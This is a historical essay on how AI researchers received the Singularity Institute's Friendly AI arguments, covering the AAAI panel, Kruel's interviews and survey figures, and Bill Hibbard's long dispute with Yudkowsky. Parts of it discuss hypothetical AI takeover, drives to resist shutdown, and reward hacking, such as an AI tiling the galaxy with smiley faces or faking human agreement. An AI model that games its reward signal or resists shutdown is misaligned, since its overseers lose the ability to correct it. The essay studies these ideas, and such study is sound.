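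Horvitz's best-known remark comes from the *Times* article, and Slashdot's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reproduced the passage. He said that something new had happened in the past five to eight years: "Technologists are replacing religion". Their ideas, he said, resonated in some ways with the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Horgan had made much the same comparison the year before. Horvitz named nobody in the quoted passage, and salvation through technology describes Kurzweil better than the Singularity Institute, which expected disaster unless someone did difficult engineering first. The comparison is also about why such ideas appeal to people, which has little bearing on whether they are true.

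Horvitz sounded less sure by January 2011, when National Public Radio interviewed him for a programme that also featured Yudkowsky. He doubted that a virtual receptionist of the kind he was working on could ever lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. When the reporter asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, there had been a mix of views, and he had "mixed feelings" himself. The kite comparison addresses the fear that existing programs will escape their makers' control, but not the question of what a much more capable system, built on purpose, might do.

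A blunter remark that has circulated alongside these came from Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, who said he was "not concerned at all about AI being friendly or not". He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was such an enormous challenge that friendliness would be relatively easy to solve.

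This comment comes from "Making HAL Your Pal", an April 2001 *Wired* story about Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, and is unrelated to the AAAI panel. It dates from the institute's first year of writing on the subject and is one of the earliest recorded reactions from an established AI researcher. He had heard the question and thought it minor, but a comment to a reporter doesn't show that he had read the treatise. His reasoning also has a gap, because we can't infer how hard it is to give a machine the right goals from how hard it is to make it intelligent. If giving it the right goals is also hard, leaving that until after it is intelligent is what the institute was warning against.

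On a mailing list that week, Yudkowsky complained that he had only just convinced the transhumanist community he was serious and now faced the same incredulity from the outside world. In one reply, Eugene Leitl, another member, sided with an anonymous sceptic who had called the work worthless speculation and asked to hear back when there was running code. Leitl added that nothing convinces people like a good demonstration. Adrian Tymes, who had once offered to help program part of Yudkowsky's plan, agreed. So people in Yudkowsky's own circle, as well as professional researchers, were asking for working software.

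### The institute's reaction

Three months after the AAAI report came out, Yudkowsky had not read it closely. In November 2009, when LessWrong collected questions for him in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Robin Hanson asked why most academic experts who had considered his main arguments did not accept his main claims. Yudkowsky asked who these experts were, and said he knew of no academic besides Hanson, Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues who had even tried to consider the arguments. Hanson said he had spoken to some of these experts informally but would not name them. He suggested that some of the AAAI panel had surely considered the arguments to some degree.

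Yudkowsky said he hadn't "particularly looked at that", though he thought others at the institute had, and he expected they would have told him of any serious analysis. He guessed that the panelists had made a "snap judgment". He contrasted them with Chalmers, who had come to the 2009 Summit as an outsider and analyzed the problem piece by piece. Yudkowsky said Chalmers would have earned a serious reply even if he had reached different conclusions. Hanson then quoted the report and argued that people who had reviewed the literature on computers designing better computers could hardly have missed the idea that the rate of improvement might depend on how intelligent the system already was. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no arguments listed. He said he respected Horvitz, but that academics had "every status incentive to dismiss the silly".

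He was right that the arguments were missing, and the panel never supplied them. When Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim report in a book, it still stated that no final report had been issued. But "snap judgment" was his guess, based on how he expected academics to behave. The panel had spent months on its discussions, though only one of its three groups worked on this question.

Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky had made it hard for the panel to do any better, because he had not written up his key arguments in a compact, standard form for journals or asked any of the members for their reasons, although AAAI had published an address for comments. Yudkowsky replied that if Horvitz came to him with questions, he would send Horvitz the 2008 chapter and organise his blog posts into a sequence with summaries. He had not tried to get that much attention from senior AI researchers because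 he expected that it would take a huge effort and probably fail even then. He mentioned Peter Norvig as an exception. They had talked a little, mostly about what goals to give an AI and hardly at all about hard takeoff.

The exchange suggests that both the institute and the profession contributed to the silence between them. Hanson cited the report again when he debated Yudkowsky in person, according to listeners' notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

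### Russell's panel in 2013

On 9 August 2013, Stuart Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, announced that its fellow Anders Sandberg would take part. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, AAAI's president from 2010 to 2012; Joanna Bryson, who had co-written a set of principles of robotics for a British research council; and Thrun, who had been at Asilomar four years earlier.

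In his opening slides, *Future of AI*, Russell cited Good's 1965 paper and told the audience that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". He then asked the panelists for the best and worst plausible outcomes of AI, whether anyone could affect which of them came about, whether the solutions were technical or social, and what to do now. Horvitz and Selman had treated catastrophe mainly as a popular belief, which their first group wanted to correct. Russell instead assumed that the field would achieve its stated aim. A researcher could accept that assumption for the sake of discussion without believing in a singularity or any particular date, and would still have to describe the worst case.

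The slides record how Russell framed the discussion but don't show whether the others agreed with him. Bryson (2013) put all five sets of slides online in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, and MIRI linked to them that October. Nobody from MIRI was on the panel, and Sandberg was the speaker with the closest ties to its work.

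## Interviews with AI researchers by email, 2011 to 2013

The AAAI panel reported a collective opinion without giving its reasons, so its report doesn't show which researchers knew the institute's argument or what they thought was wrong with it. Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, tried to find out by emailing researchers questions. His list of interviews names 36 people, most of them AI researchers.

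Kruel had donated to the institute a few times and thought its work legitimate, but he found Omohundro's argument about AI drives unconvincing. He also said he would have no way of judging anything Yudkowsky told him about AI. He was not on the institute's staff, but he emailed it to ask how to answer some of the replies, and Muehlhauser listed the interviews among useful jobs for volunteers. His email to the researchers, which he reproduced in *interview series on risks from ai*, did not mention the institute. It said that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, lesswrong.com, and that he was neither a journalist nor formally attached to a university.

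### Whom Kruel asked, and what he asked them

Kruel chose whom to interview without drawing a sample. When a reader raised the matter, he replied that he was writing to everyone who was famous, everyone listed on Wikipedia, everyone he could find by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and anyone whom readers suggested or those people linked to. He also posted answers from people who asked to take part. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, who never replied. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists six interviews that Kruel did not copy to LessWrong, including those with the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Someone who followed the series only on LessWrong missed eight of the 36 people.

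The older set of questions, which Nilsson and many others answered, ran roughly as follows:

1. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", if no global catastrophe halts progress?
2. How probable is human extinction "as a result of badly done AI"?
3. How probable is it that a human-level AGI will modify itself up to "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, days or five years?
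4. Is it important to work out how to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before trying to build AGI?
5. Do the risks from AI outweigh other risks to human survival, such as nanotechnology?
6. How aware are people of the risks from AI, compared with how aware they should be?
7. Is there a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years?

A note to the second question defined "badly done" AI as an AGI that can modify itself and "is not provably non-dangerous", which covers any self-modifying AGI without a safety proof. This was the institute's standard, and a researcher who had never heard of it had to either accept it for the sake of answering or dispute it.

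Kruel later added an eighth question, about whether people knew of theoretical designs such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Steve Rayhawk, the reader who suggested the question, hoped among other things to counter the assumption that progress in AI could only come from refining existing machine-learning programs.

Respondents and readers objected to "human-level", and by January 2012 Kruel was asking instead about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". He then added "or better, perhaps unevenly", because a reader pointed out that otherwise the machine would have to match people at everything at once. In the fourth question, he now asked how important it was to research the risks before building a self-modifying AI. Kevin Korb of Monash University complained that the probability of humans eventually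 going extinct is 1, so Kruel limited the extinction question to the next 100 years. He dropped the question about awareness, although his email still gave awareness as a reason for writing.

Neither set included a question about whether the respondent had heard of the institute or read Yudkowsky. This is the worst gap in the interviews for studying the reception of Friendly AI, and only remarks that respondents volunteered can fill it.

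### The numbers

Nils Nilsson, whose history of AI had mentioned the institute briefly, gave the most complete set of figures. He replaced "human-level intelligence" with his own test, whether AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave this a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. He put the chance of moving from there to superhuman intelligence at 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. But he put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01%.

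Readers found this combination odd. Taken at face value, the figures imply about an 80% chance (90% of 90%) of superhuman machines by the early 2100s, and then a chance of roughly one in 8,000 that they wipe people out. Nilsson may also have used his employment test to measure superhuman intelligence, which would reconcile the figures. A machine that does most jobs better than people could still be far from the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, and a reader suggested that machines designed to automate production would have less reason to harm anyone. Nilsson didn't explain, so his 90% is weak evidence that he expected an intelligence explosion in the institute's sense.

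| Respondent | 10% / 50% / 90% chance of the AI asked about | Vastly superhuman within five years | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Michael Littman | 2050 / 2062 / 2112 | 1% | "epsilon" |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Tim Finin | in 20 / 100 / 200 years | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Pat Hayes | rejected the question | zero | zero |
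| Peter Gacs | 90% only: at least 80 more years | rejected the scenario | near 1% |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | hard to guess | no figure |
| Shane Legg | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | "We just don't know" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 / 2032 / 2100 | expected slow progress | "pretty low", with precautions |
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 / 2020 / 2025 | near certain | rejected the question |
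| Monica Anderson | 2020 / 2026 / 2034 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because people answered different versions of the questions and read the same version differently. Legg's range, for example, is for extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI. Littman, a specialist in reinforcement learning at Rutgers, took the extinction question to assume that somebody had built a badly done AI, and his "epsilon" means a number close to zero. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* he added that he expected P=NP in 2050 too. Most computer scientists think P=NP is false, so he presumably didn't want anyone to rely on his dates. He had run a similar survey of his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, and thought such surveys reveal more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

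The dates split by occupation. Seven people who were trying to build general AI, or writing about it, put the 50% point at 2032 or earlier: Legg, Orseau, Loosemore, Anderson, Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall and Eray Ozkural. Nilsson, Littman, Rohrer, Finin, Korb and Donald Loveland, a pioneer of automated theorem proving, put it at 2050 or later. Carl Shulman commented under *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) that people working on AGI may think their own approach has a good chance and that, if it fails, nobody else's will succeed, which puts most of their predictions in the next few decades. But expecting AI soon did not make people afraid of it. Anderson gave a median of 2026 and no chance of extinction, because she thought any intelligence must be fallible, so people could always unplug it.

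### Who knew the argument

Legg had worked on the theory of superintelligent machines with Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian arm. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, and thought that reducing the risk needed much more money. But he disagreed with the institute about method. He said an abstract analysis of the safety of human-level AI would be "very shaky" because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work. He expected the serious study of these risks to remain fringe until researchers believed that AGI might arrive in their lifetimes.

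Loosemore also knew the institute's position and agreed that making AI friendly was "absolutely essential". He thought this would be fairly easy, and that the institute found it hard only because of its devotion to one kind of AI design. Ozkural knew of CEV and said it sounded totalitarian. He argued that scientists need machines that solve problems on request, and have no use for artificial persons with motives of their own. But he thought an autonomous agent with selfish goals would be very dangerous, mentioning Omohundro's drives.

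Nilsson had looked at LessWrong before answering. He called its goals "extremely important" and recommended an article by Omohundro. But he worried that such blogs reached only people who already agreed, and he asked how to get the same message to Fox News viewers. He thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely this century, but he still wanted work on friendliness to go on alongside work on AGI, starting with slightly more money than it had then and growing as AGI came closer. This support goes well beyond the noncommittal passage in his book.

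Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based AI researcher, accepted more of the argument than almost any other interviewee but drew a different conclusion. He had designed the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal. He rated the chance of rapid self-improvement "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own work seemed close to achieving it. He rated the chance of badly done AI wiping out humanity "low for the next few months". He thought efforts to allow only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", because once somebody published a practical recipe, many users would give their AIs many different goals. He expected competition for resources to decide which goals survived. An early reader was shocked that he had not suggested keeping the recipe secret.

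Kruel paraphrased an anonymous researcher, who already knew of the institute, as calling its people well-meaning and highly intelligent, but naive about human intelligence and without a realistic picture of what thinking is. Like the objections of Legg and Loosemore, this one concerns how minds work, not the institute's reputation. Because the interviewees were willing to answer, we can learn little from their replies about anyone whom the institute's reputation had put off.

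### The film version

Other respondents plainly had Hollywood films in mind. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, found the discussion "a little silly". He said that an AI was less likely than a pot plant to become self-aware and take over the world, as AIs do in the movies, and that the only danger came from AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona put the chance of extinction "near zero" and declined to worry about "Dr. Evil and her Annihilating AI", given the state of the planet and of public respect for science.

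Pat Hayes, who had long researched how to represent knowledge in computers, called the idea of extinction through AI "ludicrous". He saw no reason why a manufactured system would have any emotional stance towards people, or any lust for power unless someone set out to give it one. He did not address Omohundro's argument that a chess program would resist shutdown without any such emotion. In a better argument, he pictured a superintelligent machine as an unworldly boffin that answers whatever people ask and wants nothing. Such a system would have no goal that required self-preservation, so a defender of the institute would have to show that people would build some other kind. Orseau, who worked on the theory of AGI, agreed that a question-answering machine was the safest kind he could think of, but doubted that it would become as smart as its makers wanted, because it couldn't act and so couldn't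 learn on its own.

William Uther dismissed "Terminator" machines and noted that an off switch is easy to build, but he wrote that the more likely problems resembled the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom does exactly what he told it to do. This is close to what worried the institute. Uther found it less worrying because such an AI isn't trying to hurt anybody, but Yudkowsky took no comfort in the absence of malice. Uther did think friendliness "a worthwhile goal for a small number of researchers", though not an urgent one. One LessWrong reader welcomed the comparison and regretted that Uther seemed to think the institute had missed it.

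Littman's reply helps to explain why researchers brought up films so quickly. After every demonstration of a learning robot, he said, somebody asked whether it was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and the question stopped all useful discussion. He considered the public "hypersensitive" to the risks. IIIM, an AI laboratory in Iceland, used the interviews to calm such fears, announcing in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that its own Kristinn Thorisson and John Laird had helped to dispel misconceptions about computers controlling everything. Alan Bundy, who declined to answer the questions directly, had met the same worry in his public debates with the roboticist Kevin Warwick.

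Peter Gacs, who works on the theory of computation, had glanced at LessWrong and thought that the site and the questions "seem to be influenced by Raymond Kurzweil's books", which he hadn't read. Kurzweil was a poor guide to the institute's views, so this was a clear example of the confusion that critics of its transhumanist ties had in mind. Gacs still answered at length, and his 1% was higher than most of the other established academics' estimates. He thought regulating AI was impossible because people hand over decisions to machines gradually, each time for some competitive advantage. Hayes also blamed Kurzweil for "uninformed fantasies" about AI. In both cases, the association with Kurzweil affected what the researcher thought the claim was, and that misunderstanding could do as much harm as embarrassment over the association.

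### Too early to worry

A third group of researchers accepted much of the danger but thought it was a long way off. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people were not more concerned. But AI seemed so difficult that he wasn't worried at present, and he expected people to take safeguards. Korb called the risks of self-modifying AI "the key issue in the ethics of AI" and wrote that the research might have to stop without a good case for safety. He added that no project was anywhere near success.

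Cohen was "quite sure" that a machine able to read and understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months, but he thought building such a machine was well beyond anyone's reach. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in knowledge representation, likewise rated the chance of rapid self-improvement as "good", and he rated the chance of extinction as low. The AAAI panel had reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but some established researchers evidently doubted only that a machine capable of starting one would be built soon. Littman disputed the explosion itself, arguing that intelligence requires trying things out in the world, so introspection cannot rapidly increase it.

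Two of the older professors expected machines to replace humans and were calm about it. Loveland put the chance of eventual human extinction at 95%, including gradual evolution into artificial life, and hoped that humanity would last long enough to be, in effect, "taken over by another type of intelligence". Michael Dyer called the loss of human dominance a foregone conclusion. Neither shared Yudkowsky's view that the machines' values would determine whether this was a tragedy.

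### Refusals, wording and the comments

These answers can't show what share of AI researchers held a given view, because Kruel reported in June 2011 that most of the people he had written to had not replied, and he gave no count. He later printed short replies from eleven people who had refused to answer or to let him publish their answers. One was "a roboticist and not a futurist". Another felt too poorly informed to express a firm opinion in public. A third worked for a company whose policies forbade it, and a fourth thought speculation about AI was best left to science fiction writers. None of the eleven gave transhumanism or the institute as a reason. A researcher who objected to either might well not have told a stranger, but most of the reasons the eleven gave reflect ordinary professional caution.

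The wording of the questions also made some answers hard to interpret. When asked whether it was important to make AI provably friendly first, Littman said no, because he thought it impossible, and pointed out that humans aren't provably friendly either. Loveland also thought it impossible but said that it was important to try. A tally would put them on opposite sides even though they agreed about proof. Wang and Hall also used their answers to discuss whether such a proof made sense. A plain question about whether safety research was worthwhile, which Kruel eventually adopted, would have been more informative.

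The answers were also not independent, because Kruel posted them as they came in. Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes, and Rohrer said he had been enjoying the earlier replies.

Respondents could also read the comments, and LessWrong readers were often rude. They said one expert was missing the point and corrected another on the nature of compilers. A reader who knew some computer science replied that he was sick of the lack of charity and the experts almost certainly knew more than their critics. One researcher told Kruel, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another joked about not posting anything after seeing the comments.

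People close to the institute had feared that such emails would put researchers off. In June 2011 Shulman warned that unsolicited emails and criticism from laymen might sour researchers on the subject just before Bostrom's academic book on it, which Shulman expected in 2012. Paul Christiano thought that the question about self-improvement within hours would make Kruel look uninformed. He wrote that the main effect might be to make researchers "less receptive to serious arguments" about AI risk, and suggested asking fewer questions in a less loaded way. Neither warning shows that anyone was put off, but a researcher who first encountered the subject through this email could reasonably have thought it eccentric.

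Kruel replied that he had twice asked LessWrong for help with the questions and had changed them both times. He also doubted that anyone could ask many researchers about this without sounding a bit wacky. The quarrel spread to the wiki page about the series. The edit history of *interview series on risks from ai* shows that one edit described the project as "unreflective, poorly thought-out" and another removed those words.

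### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put similar questions to four defined groups, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). In their letter to participants, they promised anonymity and asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. This should have made it easier for sceptics, and for people who would speak freely only in private, to take part. They also said that the results would go into Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could guess the sender's concerns.

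Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses, an overall rate of 31%. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, 65% of the people approached through two AGI conferences replied, but only 29% of the 100 most cited AI authors and 10% of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence did. A little under half of the fourth group, from a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences from which the two most responsive groups were drawn, so those people knew who was writing to them. About seven in ten of the most cited researchers did not reply even to a request that came from an Oxford address and promised anonymity, so little can be inferred from researchers' failure to answer a blogger.

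They defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to Nilsson's test. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among AGI participants and 2050 among respondents from the Greek association, a much smaller gap than among Kruel's respondents. But AGI participants made up over 40% of the sample, so the combined figures lean towards the views of people who had chosen to work on the problem.

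Respondents also judged how such machines would turn out for humanity, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom reported that they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, far above the zero and near-zero estimates of extinction that Kruel collected. Part of the difference must come from the question, since an outcome can be bad without killing everyone, and Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that the machines existed. The large share of AGI researchers among the respondents and their anonymity may explain some of the rest. A researcher who had never read Yudkowsky could have thought that AI might well go badly and still have told a stranger that extinction was a silly idea, which would fit both sets of answers.

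## Bill Hibbard's dispute with the institute, 2001 to 2014

Most of Kruel's respondents answered him once, but Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued with the institute for about a decade. He kept the emails on his web pages, so both sides survive. He worked at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center and wrote about visualisation, the use of computers to turn data into pictures. He was not a professor of AI, and he was happy to post on transhumanist mailing lists, so his case can't show whether transhumanism put academics off. But he read the institute's documents closely enough to attack them section by section.

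### The 2001 proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page column for the newsletter *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) began from a worry much like Yudkowsky's. He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and far more intelligent ones soon after. He thought rules like Asimov's laws of robotics would not restrain them because rules are ambiguous, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

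Hibbard instead wanted to give the machines unconditional love for all humans. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that is rewarded.

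Hibbard saw some of the pitfalls, such as that a machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He therefore proposed a mother's love for each of her children as the model. He also wanted regulations requiring machines to love people, like the safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He published a book with the same title in 2002. Yudkowsky had read an online version of it by June 2006. That summer he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite, so he evidently didn't count Hibbard's book as one.

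### Four criticisms

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to two mailing lists. In it he attacked *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter guidelines that went with it. Yudkowsky answered point by point the next day.

The first disagreement was about politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting individuals' good intentions was dangerous. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing billions of dollars, and thought the corporations and governments that owned them would choose profit, or political and military power, as the AIs' values. Only a broad public movement, he argued, could force these owners to protect everyone's interests.

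Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, while anyone who didn't would cause a disaster whatever values they had chosen. "There is nothing to fight over", he wrote. This argument leaves out an owner who knows how and chooses selfish values. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a person capable of learning the skill would use it for something "so small and mean". That seems at odds with his argument that intelligence does not bring benevolence, though he may have thought humans a special case.

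Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that there would be no hard takeoff, that AI morality is an easy problem, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. In his reply, Hibbard denied ever having said that safe AI was easy to build or simple to regulate. He pointed out that governments inspected nuclear plants, and he thought unsafe AI was certain without regulation.

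Ben Goertzel suggested that the real difference between Hibbard and Yudkowsky was how quickly they expected the singularity to follow the first intelligent machines. Hibbard largely agreed. He expected it to take years or decades, which would give the public time to become alarmed and governments time to act. He conceded that if the change came too fast for that, regulation would come too late to matter. He also thought regulation would do more harm than good in 2003, when no machine was close to real intelligence. Their political disagreement therefore depended heavily on takeoff speed, the least secure step in the institute's argument.

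Hibbard's second criticism was that the guidelines for how an AI should revise its own goals used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so whoever built the AI could choose meanings that suited themselves. Yudkowsky immediately conceded the point, replying, "Yes, I know. CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that exist in the world, the AI's sensory information and computations it knows how to perform. But he was scared of somebody getting the definitions wrong, and did not accept that selfish builders were the main danger.

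Hibbard's third criticism was that *Creating Friendly AI* left it to the programmers to decide what values would guide the AI until it became superintelligent. The treatise defined friendliness through an analysis of human minds into layers, some common to all people and some personal, from which the AI would work out a shared altruism. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this. Yudkowsky said that a young AI should not meddle in the real world at all, and should do what its programmers told it if it had to act. He granted that the theory was unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. Hibbard agreed about limiting a young AI's access to the world, but pointed out that it could hardly learn what all humans have in common without meeting a great many of them.

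In the fourth exchange, Hibbard wrote that Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, was not a *sufficient* model of intelligence, because intelligence also needs sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky answered as though Hibbard had claimed to have found a non-Bayesian way of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard replied that he had never said "Non-Bayesian". He meant that the institute had put parts of intelligence into its theory of friendliness. For example, the guidelines required an AI to model the process that had created it, which Hibbard thought any sufficiently intelligent machine would do anyway as part of modelling the world. Yudkowsky's better reply, which he gave briefly, was that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian decision-making, so the model already included it. Hibbard thought that reasoning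 depended on learning instead, since animals evolved learning first.

Durant Schoon, a list member who sided with Yudkowsky, argued that an AI should understand *why* its values are good, so that it could reconstruct them if something corrupted them. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. An AI that judges some values better than others needs a standard to judge by, which was why Yudkowsky had needed words like "good". The institute could hardly dispute this principle, because it also assumed that intelligence alone does not supply goals, but the principle does not require the starting values to be as simple as a smile.

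### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that no advocate of regulation had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard sent a draft three days later. It covered any machine that learns and can perform at least $N$ mathematical operations per second, and he guessed $10^{15}$ for $N$. The draft required such a machine to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, and to recognise happiness using an algorithm that experts on human behaviour had trained. For comparison, he pointed to a large computing centre that performed $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Weather models, most of which don't learn, would be exempt, and other harmless programs could apply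 for exemption.

Hibbard wrote more about enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build machines above the limit. Chips a thousand or ten thousand times weaker than $N$ would contain a mechanism to detect when someone had joined them into a large cluster, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. This would be easier than watching every programmer because there are few chip factories. Police would recruit informers in illegal projects, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. A looser version would license private projects and put inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, and that a design needing only $10^{11}$ operations per second would undermine the plan.

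Yudkowsky objected that the draft would require something lethal. He argued that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy the definition of happiness, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

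So Hibbard met half of the challenge. He produced a rule that inspectors could have tried to apply, but Yudkowsky did not think it would help, and whether it would depended on the technical question they would argue over for years. The draft also separates regulation from the goal of happiness, which Hibbard had joined. A government could limit the computing power of learning machines and inspect large projects without prescribing happiness as the goal, so Yudkowsky's mannequin example is not an argument against those measures.

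Yudkowsky also objected to legislators. He wrote that "Democracy has known bugs" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. In a note he later added to his critique, Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the general public and compared it to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. When the first Singularity Summit invited questions in May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce the institute's design without governments?

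### A galaxy of tiny smiling faces

A month later, in the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story about a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which he tells at more length in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on the dispute. In the story, Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 new photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and said that it might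 not be true.

Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. He had also changed the design in a 2004 paper, letting the machine keep learning to recognise happiness instead of hard-wiring that ability, with people's agreement as the reward.

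Hibbard became the institute's example of a mistake partly because he had published on the subject. Yudkowsky explained that his editors wanted him to quote named people, and that most of those who held the view had expressed it only in conversation or by email. He had looked through Hibbard's articles for a version he could cite, and described the one he found as coming from a peer-reviewed AI journal, though Hibbard called it a "column".

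In his next message, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or would produce unfriendly intelligence. He argued that a machine clever enough to take over a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face was a contradiction. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) repeated this argument publicly and accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones.

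A trained system can tell human smiles from smiley faces if somebody thinks of putting smiley faces among the training examples. Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, since they are different patterns of pixels, but said the issue was which of them it would count as a smile. Suppose the examples of smiles are three human smiles, and the examples of other things are dogs, cats and boats. "Human smile" and "anything with an upturned mouth" fit these examples equally well.

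The 2008 essay puts numbers on this. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are

$$K = 2^{65{,}536}$$

possible pictures. A concept sorts every one of them into "smile" or "not a smile", which makes $2^K$ possible concepts. Each new labelled picture halves the number of concepts that still fit, so $n$ different pictures leave $2^{K-n}$, and no practical $n$ makes a dent in that. The system has to choose among the rest by some built-in preference for certain patterns, and the programmers may not share it or even know what it is.

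Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 15 June that people constantly agree with one another about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them too if it was rewarded for agreeing. This is a reasonable answer to the argument about counting, because people also learn "smile" from a limited number of examples. Hibbard accepted Yudkowsky's wording that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", in place of his own "recognize".

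But having the right concept of a smile doesn't determine what the machine will do with it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. Once it no longer had to please people to get smiles, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. Such an AI would recognise smiles correctly but value the smile itself, whereas Hibbard wanted it to value the happiness that smiles usually indicate. It might understand what Hibbard had meant and still pursue smiles. This removes the contradiction Hibbard saw, although the picture of a machine fooled by cartoon faces had invited his objection.

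The 2004 design still has the same difficulty in a different form. If people's agreement defines happiness, a powerful machine can manufacture things that express agreement. Yudkowsky's example was tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard expected intelligence to prevent this too, because a machine with a good model of the world would learn that drugs and dolls do not make people happy in the long term. But learning this would prevent the problem only if the machine already aimed at long-term happiness.

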